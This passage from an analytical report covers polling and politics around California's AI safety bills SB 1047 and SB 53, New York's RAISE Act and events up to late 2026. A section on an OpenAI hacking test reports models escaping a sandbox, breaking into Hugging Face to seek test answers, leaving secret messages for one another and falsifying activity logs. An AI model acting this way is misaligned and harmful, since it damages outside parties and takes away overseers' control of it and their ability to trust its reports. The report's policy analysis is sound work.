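| 11–13 September | YouGov, for Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Almost the same as in May | 78% support; 80% want Newsom to sign |
| 13–14 September | AIPI, with Dean Ball | 1,018 likely California voters | Safety protocols, audits, a new board and lawsuits, with arguments from both sides | 62% support, 25% oppose |
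| 12–25 September | USC, Cal Poly Pomona and Cal State Long Beach | 1,685 likely California voters | A duty on developers of advanced models to adopt safety measures | 56.9% support, 14.7% oppose |

The YouGov poll confirms the May result less strongly than it appears to. Economic Security Project Action said that the national figures "echo" those from California, but YouGov had reused almost all of the description that David Binder Research wrote for the other sponsor. If that description was too flattering, it could have skewed both polls.

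### One bill, two descriptions

The widest gap among the California polls is between the sponsors' poll in May and the Chamber's in August.

| | Sponsors' question | Chamber's question |
|---|---|---|
| Companies affected | Those developing "the next generation of most powerful AI systems" | "small startup companies" |
| Role of the state | The Attorney General can hold careless companies accountable | A new agency determines how companies can develop AI, and "state bureaucrats" give orders |
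| Dangers of AI | Biological weapons, a power grid shutdown, disruption of the financial system | None |
| Costs of the bill | None | Fines of tens of millions of dollars, and lost jobs and investment |
| Support | 77% | 28% |

Sampling error can explain only a few points of the 49-point gap. A change in public opinion between May and August doesn't explain the gap well either, because AIPI found 65 per cent support less than a week before the Chamber's poll and 70 per cent in another poll that month.

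A better explanation is that most respondents knew little about the bill and formed an opinion from the wording of the question, which pollsters call a framing effect. Someone who has never heard of SB 1047 can sincerely favour reasonable safeguards against biological weapons and also oppose letting bureaucrats fine small startups. Those answers reflect something of the person's values, but they are weak evidence of what that person would think of the bill after reading it.

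The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Just before the Chamber's respondents reached SB 1047, they read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years, a very large increase for a state with roughly 18 million jobs. They were then asked how important it was for California to lead the AI industry, and 80 per cent said very or somewhat important. The next question presented the bill as a threat to investment and jobs. Bold Decision did not try the questions in another order, so it is unknown how much of the opposition came from what respondents had read and answered beforehand.

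### Were the questions fair?

Wiener called the Chamber's question the most "manipulative push poll question" he had ever seen and said it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". A Democratic strategist unconnected to the bill told The American Prospect that the wording was "really badly biased". The Chamber's poll was a real survey with a loaded question, not a push poll in the strict sense, which is a campaign message disguised as a survey. The Chamber's spokeswoman, Denise Davis, replied that the wording came directly from the bill.

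Part of the Chamber's question had a basis in the bill. When Bold Decision interviewed people, the bill still included the Frontier Model Division, and fines could reach tens of millions of dollars for a very expensive model. But the duties applied only to developers of very expensive models, so the phrase "small startup companies" was badly misleading. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) listed the bill's scope among the things opponents had misdescribed.

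The question also went out of date when Wiener removed the new division days after the interviews. The Chamber was still promoting the poll shortly before the final Assembly vote on 28 August. According to The American Prospect, it got the result into Politico's California newsletter without at first publishing the full question.

The sponsors' question was closer to the bill, but it also deserves criticism. It gave no argument against the bill and left out the new division, the certificate under penalty of perjury and the shutdown requirement. All three were in the May text, and opponents disliked them most. David Binder Research then told respondents more about the bill's main provisions, and support rose from 77 to 82 per cent. The rise is unsurprising because the poll was sponsor-funded.

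AIPI's July question was a much fairer test because it presented both sides' arguments and put the opponents' last. But it described opponents as accusing supporters of "fear mongering" and complaining about red tape, which is not how a thoughtful opponent would put the case. Each side could also find a question about federal policy that suited it. When the Chamber asked people to choose between federal and state policy, respondents preferred federal policy by 51 to 25 per cent. When AIPI asked whether California should lead on regulation or avoid harsh rules, respondents preferred leading by 57 to 16 per cent. A person could easily give both answers. Wiener himself preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for it.

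### The poll that both sides wrote

After critics objected to its earlier polls, AIPI wrote a new one with Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047. Respondents read that the bill would require safety protocols, audits and certificates of compliance. They also read opponents' argument that it could concentrate power in the industry by harming open-source AI, and supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Sixty-two per cent supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it.

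The wording was imperfect. The pollsters told respondents that a new state board would regulate AI models, although the final bill gave most of that work to an existing agency, and this time they put the supporters' arguments last. But an informed opponent had helped choose the arguments. USC's pollsters, who were not campaigning on the bill, found similar support, at 56.9 per cent. This suggests that a modest majority of Californians liked the bill when it was described fairly.

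The later questions in the joint poll are more interesting than the headline, because AIPI put them to the same people.

| Question | All voters: for–against | Democrats for | Republicans for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose the bill, after a description and short arguments | 62–25 | 68% | 53% |
| Agree more with supporters or opponents, after further arguments | 54–28 | 61% | 46% |
| Agree more with supporters or critics, after hearing who they were | 48–33 | 50% | 47% |

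The supporters' lead fell from 37 points to 15 as respondents heard more. In the last question, the critics included Nancy Pelosi and London Breed, and the supporters included Elon Musk, Hinton, Bengio and the Service Employees International Union. Between the second and third questions, agreement with the supporters fell by 11 points among Democrats and barely changed among Republicans, as one would expect if some Democrats followed Pelosi or distrusted Musk.

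The comparison suggests that the majority was fairly soft, and that the Democrats who opposed the bill could have reduced it further if they had campaigned among voters instead of mostly addressing Newsom and the legislature. But agreeing with one side's arguments is different from supporting a bill, and the arguments changed along with the names.

### Approval is different from importance

David Binder Research found that 86 per cent of voters considered AI safety rules an important priority for California, and 61 per cent a very important one. This is little evidence of how AI compared with other issues, because the question asked only about AI and a voter can call every issue important.

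When the Latino Community Foundation's survey asked about the top issues facing the country, Latino voters named the cost of living, housing and jobs. Stocktonia reported that 57 per cent chose the cost of living and inflation as most important. Yet about 80 per cent also said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported regulating AI to make it "safe, secure and trustworthy". That wording probably encouraged agreement, since few people would say they wanted AI to be unsafe. SB 1047 also did not address job losses, though Governing's *What Do California Latinos Think About AI?* reported that respondents' worries were largely about work, with 44 per cent choosing the view that AI was a bad idea that would cost jobs.

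AIPI got a much smaller figure in July, when it named SB 1047 instead of an appealing goal and asked how people would react if their state representative supported the bill. Thirty-eight per cent said they would be more likely to vote for that representative, 16 per cent said more likely to vote against, and 47 per cent said it would make no difference. Even this probably overstates the effect, since respondents had just answered a dozen questions about the bill. AIPI acknowledged in its releases that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics".

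The same survey shows how tentative people's opinions were. After reading the description, 59 per cent supported the bill and 22 per cent were unsure. When asked whether their own legislators should vote for it, only 47 per cent said yes and 38 per cent were unsure. When asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, 60 per cent chose "just right". The published results record nobody as unsure on that question, so people who were unsure on the earlier questions seem to have defaulted to the middle option.

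Respondents also liked the bill's aims more than the institutions it would create. Seventy-four per cent favoured safety measures to prevent hazardous capabilities, but only 53 per cent favoured the Frontier Model Division and 54 per cent the public computing cluster, with about a third unsure about each institution. The Chamber found that 87 per cent of likely voters had recently heard "a lot" or "some" about AI, but this does not show that they knew about a particular bill in Sacramento.

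### Opinion about rules like SB 53's

All nine polls were about SB 1047, so they do not measure what Californians thought of SB 53 when Newsom signed it. Later surveys make it likely that voters would have approved of SB 53 too, but they had different respondents and covered somewhat different topics.

In May 2025, while Congress was considering a ban on state AI laws, 59 per cent of 1,022 voters surveyed nationally opposed putting a ten-year ban in the budget bill, according to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*. Seventy-three per cent wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, an option not offered in the Chamber's poll, which had made respondents choose between the two.

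A Massachusetts poll in 2026 covered measures closer to those in SB 53. GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) reports that voters generally supported nine measures, including reports of urgent safety problems within 24 hours, protection for employees who raise concerns, yearly updates of safety plans and penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 has a version of each of these. Massachusetts voters are not Californians, but rules this mild would probably be popular in California too.

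The best recent evidence from California covers only one congressional district, that of Jay Obernolte, a Republican who was proposing to bar states from regulating the development of AI models. In a survey of 866 likely voters in May 2026, 56 per cent opposed weakening the state's laws on catastrophic AI risk, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026). The group was campaigning against Obernolte's bill, and "weaken" is a loaded word in a question about safety.

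The survey is more useful for comparing issues. Forty-three per cent of respondents said they would be less likely to back a candidate who supported weakening the catastrophic risk laws, compared with 53 per cent for weakening chatbot protections and 56 per cent for letting data centres bypass local communities. Catastrophic risk, the subject of SB 1047 and SB 53, therefore still mattered less to respondents' votes than AI problems closer to home.

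### Did the figures reach the people who decided?

A majority supported SB 1047 before Newsom vetoed it. If a similar majority supported SB 53 a year later, public support alone cannot explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. It could still have made signing SB 53 more attractive once he had other reasons to do so.

The blog post *SB 1047 our side of the story* calls "The Average Californian" the bill's most important supporter and suggests that popularity helped it through the legislature. The timing makes this unlikely for the first vote, since the Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, while David Binder Research was still interviewing people. Polls may have mattered more in the Assembly in August, by reassuring members that they were unlikely to lose their seats by voting yes. AIPI's July poll would have helped, since 38 per cent of respondents were more likely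 to vote for a supporter of the bill and 16 per cent were more likely to vote against one.

Legislators did at least talk about public opinion. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose committee handled both bills, told KQED that "the public and lawmakers" would not accept another round of no regulation. She was speaking about AI bills in general and cited no poll. When the Assembly passed SB 1047, Wiener's office claimed "overwhelming, bipartisan support" in public polling and said technology workers were even more likely than other people to favour the bill. That comparison appears to be based on AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, in which 64 per cent of technology workers supported the bill, compared with 59 per cent of all voters. The margin of error was 5.2 points for the full sample and is larger for a subgroup, so the difference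 could easily be due to chance.

In early August, AIPI polled people on several changes that Anthropic wanted, which allows a direct test of whether polls shaped the text. Fifty-six per cent wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division and 16 per cent wanted to remove it. Sixty-nine per cent wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, while 17 per cent preferred liability only afterwards. AIPI told policymakers to "take note of this undeniable public mandate". Just over a week later, Wiener removed the division and limited most fines to cases where harm had already occurred. He kept broad whistleblower protections, which 69 per cent had favoured, but narrowed those in SB 53 in 2025 after companies objected. On these points, a detailed letter and private negotiation evidently influenced the text more than majority support in a poll did.

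Wiener may still have taken public opinion into account. A legislator can reasonably give up a popular clause to save a popular bill, and few voters would have noticed what happened to the Frontier Model Division. But the polls gave him little bargaining power over particular clauses, because nobody expected voters to punish a company or a senator for the loss of one.

There is even less evidence that Newsom used the polls. He gave other reasons for both decisions, and he had grounds to discount the polls because both sides had used loaded ones in the debate. USC published the most neutral poll on 30 September, the day after he vetoed SB 1047.

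Newsom was willing to oppose popular measures. The USC survey also covered Proposition 36, a ballot measure to increase penalties for theft and drug crimes, which 57.9 per cent of respondents supported, about the same share as for SB 1047. Newsom publicly opposed the proposition during the election campaign, although voters cared much more about crime than about frontier models. He was therefore unlikely to sign an AI bill just because 57 per cent of voters supported it.

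The polls were most visibly useful as publicity. The Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) described AIPI's 59 per cent as "broad and overwhelming support". On their campaign page, *Help spread the word!*, the sponsors told influencers that "80% of Americans" supported the regulation. After the veto, in a statement quoted in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, they listed "77% of California voters" as members of their coalition, although that figure came from people approving a paragraph about safety testing in May. The campaign's 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September are a better measure of how many people were willing to act on the bill.

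### Would a second veto have cost more?

AIPI tried to turn public support for SB 1047 into a political threat to Newsom. It headlined its later August poll with the claim that Californians would blame him for an AI-enabled catastrophe if he vetoed the bill. But such a catastrophe may never happen, and people are poor at predicting whom they would blame for one. Newsom evidently accepted the risk of blame when he vetoed the bill.

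By 2025 Newsom had more to lose from a veto. A second one would have left the state with no frontier AI law, and supporters could have said that he had twice overruled a majority. After the first veto, some of them had warned that the industry's next opponents would be less moderate. Ball took that possibility seriously enough to urge the AI safety movement not to join a broader campaign against AI, though he admitted that, given public sentiment, joining might be "the path of least resistance".

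This is the most plausible way public opinion could have helped SB 53, but there is little evidence for it, and Wiener made the bill milder than SB 1047.

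## October 2025 to December 2026: the law is tested and the companies change position

SB 53 soon helped to weaken a stricter bill in New York. The state's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have banned developers from releasing frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The technology industry lobbied against it, and in November the super PAC Leading the Future announced that it would campaign against Bores. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed rewriting nearly the whole bill to resemble SB 53.

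Some companies that stood to gain from the rewrite had resisted SB 53 itself. The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025) reported that Meta, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and TechNet had lobbied against the bill because they preferred uniform federal rules. OpenAI's Jason Kwon said the company had not opposed it, but a company can push for changes privately without formally opposing a bill. Once California had its law, these companies were much better off with a copy of it in New York than with a second, stricter set of rules.

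New York's legislators resisted part of the rewrite. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that they amend it to match a compromise.

| | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act after the compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Over $100 million spent on computing | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
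| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |

The legislators also secured a dedicated office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers, and a requirement that developers describe their safety measures "in detail", whereas SB 53 requires them only to describe their approach. New York's final law therefore improved on California's disclosure rules but dropped the ban on dangerous releases. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

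### The federal order against state laws

On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. In the same order, he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with onerous laws. Weeks earlier, 36 attorneys general from both parties had urged Congress to keep a ban on state AI laws out of the annual defence bill, according to *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, from the California Attorney General's Office.

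The order did not stop SB 53 from taking effect on 1 January 2026. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that SB 53 was invalid. The Justice Department announced a task force for such lawsuits in January. Lawyers have suggested that the government could challenge New York's law as compelled speech or as a burden on interstate commerce. The speech argument would fit SB 53 at least as well, because nearly everything the law requires of developers is a statement. The light requirements that made SB 53 acceptable to Newsom may have left it more exposed to this argument than SB 1047 would have been.

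Wiener responded by offering SB 53 as a national standard. At a conference in Washington in February 2026 he called it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Other advocates of regulation thought SB 53 too weak for this purpose. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out that the state had no systematic way to check whether companies kept their promises and would have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group also quoted Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

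### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability internally, with the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks switched off. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its test.

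The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

Most of the law's definition clearly excludes the attack. Stolen or altered model weights count only if they lead to death or injury, a condition Wiener accepted in the last round of bargaining. Nobody has reported that OpenAI lost any weights. A catastrophic risk that materializes also counts, but nobody has reported deaths or damage anywhere near the law's thresholds. OpenAI had plainly lost control of its models, but a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone.

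The clause on deception comes closer, because it requires no injury, only that a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The agents had left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs, according to a report by the research nonprofit METR. The clause excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking. KQED therefore read the exclusion too broadly when it wrote that SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and the exclusion applies only to this clause. The state could have argued that the false logs were reportable, but it would still have had to show that they revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. Snow also testified about two weeks before METR published its findings.

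A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That aim is sensible for ordinary break-ins, which other laws cover, but it is a poor reason to leave out a developer losing control of its own models, the kind of event that worried the people who wrote the law. New York adopted the same definition, so its shorter deadline would not have produced a report either.

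### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed several provisions of SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Whether the bill would have done so depends on the provision.

| Provision of SB 1047 | Did it fit the attack? | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report to the Attorney General within 72 hours | Probably | The state would have learned of the attack even if OpenAI had kept quiet |
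| Yearly third-party audit from 2026 | Yes | Uncertain, since the first audit might not have been finished by July |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | Small, because OpenAI did not yet know that its models were attacking anyone |
| Reasonable care | Only as far as the models posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Possible court order to improve the testing |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | No, because it allowed reasonable evaluation | None |
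| Fines | Only if OpenAI had broken one of its duties | Damage to Hugging Face's property could have been enough harm for a fine |

Wiener's case is strongest on reporting. SB 1047's final text defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in any of several ways, including a model acting on its own in a manner no user had requested and a critical failure of technical controls. Both describe what happened in July. The state would have had the stronger argument that the risk had demonstrably increased, because hundreds of agents had escaped, coordinated with one another and attacked an unrelated company's servers. OpenAI could have replied that breaking into one company did not demonstrably make mass casualties or $500 million of damage more likely.

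Officials would have learned little from a report in July that they did not soon read in the news. An earlier report could have been more useful, because OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. It is unknown whether that activity was serious enough for SB 1047 to cover. The outside investigators could examine only 18 days in June and July, and they agreed not to study how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

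It is much less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the bill would have required companies to take more measures against losses of control. It would have done so only for losses of control that threatened critical harm, and a company could have thought its sandbox was a reasonable measure until the models got out. An auditor would have checked whether OpenAI followed its safety plan and might easily have missed a flaw that nobody knew about. An unnamed former OpenAI employee made the more modest claim that SB 1047 would have sped up state policy by roughly two years. This is plausible for audits, since the state would already have had rules for auditors and some experience of their work.

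Newsom's office did not address any of these provisions. His spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, replied that Mission Local had ignored SB 53 in its question, and that the law was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law does require yearly recommendations for updates, but only the legislature can act on them, and Gallegos did not dispute that the vetoed bill would have required a report. Lofgren and Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had asked for the veto, also stood by their position. In July, before he made his claim about SB 1047, Wiener himself had told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong, which is compatible with thinking it weaker than the bill it replaced.

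### The auditing laws

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about outside checks on AI. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for independent verification organisations to assess AI systems. AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, requires the Government Operations Agency to open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars anyone unregistered from performing the audits the laws cover, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The law firm WilmerHale notes in a review on Mondaq that auditors must keep their records for at least ten years.

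SB 1047 would have had the same agency regulate auditors, but it would also have required every covered developer to hire one each year. As Kuang points out, the new laws do not require companies to use auditors. A frontier developer can therefore still assess itself, although Bauer-Kahan says in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that the state "cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework".

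The laws also define an audit as an assessment of what a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 lets each large developer choose what to promise in its safety framework. An audit of compliance with SB 53 would therefore mostly check whether the developer kept those promises, and a developer with a vague framework could pass easily.

A good argument for regulating auditors before requiring audits is that few firms can examine a frontier model, which is why the July 2025 version of SB 53 delayed its audits until 2030. But a market for frontier audits may develop slowly if no company has to buy one. Newsom does not seem to object to compulsory audits in principle, because on 10 September he signed SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots.

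### Why did the companies change position?

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, and in 2025 it asked for California's rules to give way to federal or European ones. After the attack, its leaders called for SB 53 to be strengthened, according to Mission Local. On 9 September, the day Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, OpenAI announced its support for both bills, too late to affect their text or the legislature's votes. Anthropic also endorsed both bills.

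Companies had little to lose by supporting these mild terms, which set rules for auditors they did not have to hire. Even so, the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it did not want a Californian system while national and international standards were still developing. The mild terms also do not fully explain OpenAI's shift, because it backed a compulsory audit that same month. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, supported a provision in a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, under which an independent organisation would judge the largest developers' safety protocols. OpenAI had not previously supported such a federal mandate, and it did not endorse the whole bill.

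Federal politics may partly explain why OpenAI came to support compulsory audits in September. OpenAI had preferred national rules since 2024, and one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, Jay Obernolte, wanted to stop states from regulating how companies develop models. OpenAI could therefore accept a federal audit to avoid many different state ones. But it had preferred national rules for two years without supporting compulsory audits, so that preference alone doesn't explain the change.

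The incidents explain the timing better. By then Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had gained access to outside systems without permission, and it is hard for a company to argue that the risk is hypothetical after its own agents have attacked someone else's systems. OpenAI had another reason to look cooperative, because Attorney General Rob Bonta was investigating it.

The employees' warnings probably mattered less for these endorsements, though they are hard to separate from the incidents that prompted many of them. OpenAI's chief scientist had signed the July letter on slowing AI development, so the concern had reached its management. An Anthropic researcher's resignation, with a warning that AI could "kill all humans", caused more alarm in the press, but the resignation came in the week of the signing, when OpenAI had probably already settled its position.

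A Massachusetts bill is the best test of how far the companies had moved. It would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months. Anthropic backed it, while OpenAI backed a narrower version, according to the Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan. The incidents had made OpenAI more willing to accept outside checks, but it still bargained over how burdensome they would be. Kuang reports that both companies later committed to third-party monitoring. That should make a legal duty easier for them to accept, much as their published safety policies did before SB 53.

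### SB 53's first year

Nobody outside the government and the companies can say how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53. The statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, exempts the reports from public records requests. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the emergency office's first summary for the legislature as due on 1 January 2027. OpenAI must normally send the office a confidential summary of internal risks every three months. Those summaries might have mentioned its trouble containing agents, but the public cannot see them either. Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had handled the bill, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

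Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms. That approach works only if the state learns about risks when they are demonstrated. In the summer of 2026, it learned about the most important one from Hugging Face, from OpenAI's voluntary disclosure and from investigators OpenAI had chosen to admit. Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted something close to this.

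In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi and twelve co-authors, led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. They call it a "critical first step" and write that risks once thought hypothetical have become documented concerns. They think California still needs more capable evaluators and enough information about serious incidents, and must prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. They also consider some basic questions unsettled, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports.

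The Carnegie group was close to the law it assessed. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led Newsom's working group and has since joined Anthropic as its chief global affairs officer. Another author now works at the emergency office that receives the reports, and Dean Ball, who advised the project, has moved to OpenAI. They know the subject well, and their closeness to the law makes their request for better incident reporting more convincing and their favourable view of the overall approach less surprising.

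### The state sues OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had misled the public about the safety of its testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large. According to the complaint, OpenAI reported over 80 cases in which agents had escaped its control during tests. The figure is not a count of separate cyberattacks, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

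OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to single out one company over a problem that every major lab had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published technical reports and stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other labs' failures do not show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate, though they may make it harder to prove that OpenAI was unusually careless.

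Bonta apparently found older laws more useful than SB 53. They let him ask a judge to change how OpenAI tests its models and to take any profits from the alleged misconduct, while SB 53 mainly provides for fines. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, far more than the $2,500 he requested, but he would first have to prove a breach of the law's narrow duties. The lawsuit also shows that California could still take legal action after the veto of SB 1047. Wiener had told critics in 2024 that developers could already be sued for harm they caused. State law did not clearly require developers to take care before harm occurred, and a court will now have to decide whether general laws impose that duty.

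### Newsom's last weeks and Wiener's new seat

The experts Newsom convened that autumn proposed restoring much of what had been bargained away in 2024 and 2025. They recommended compulsory testing, emergency shutdowns, reports within 48 hours, whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees, and a surcharge on audit fees to pay for CalCompute. They also wanted the state to consider assigning auditors to companies. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes a METR employee who told state senators that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs that hire them. One proposal, to let the government limit the use of AI to design new AI, went beyond SB 1047.

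Anthropic said through Cuéllar that it was encouraged to see the report advance the discussion of independent evaluation, but the statement did not endorse a bill. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". In February Wiener had predicted that audits might return under the next governor, but Newsom tried to bring them back first. On 23 November he said his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). The legislature was due to return on 7 December. Newsom was willing to call a special session, but he expected his successor to finish the work five or six months later if lawmakers did not act (KALW, *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office*, 2026).

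By then the state's finances depended on AI even more than they had at the time of the veto. Investment in the industry, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, had helped turn a budget deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill mainly because he feared losing tax revenue, that fear was no longer enough to stop him from proposing stricter rules. But he was about to leave office, and some of the companies had stopped resisting.

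Wiener was leaving Sacramento too. The Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026) reports that he won Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress in November, although she had endorsed his opponent, Connie Chan, who conceded the day after the election. He has promised to introduce AI safety legislation in Congress, which has yet to pass a comprehensive AI law.
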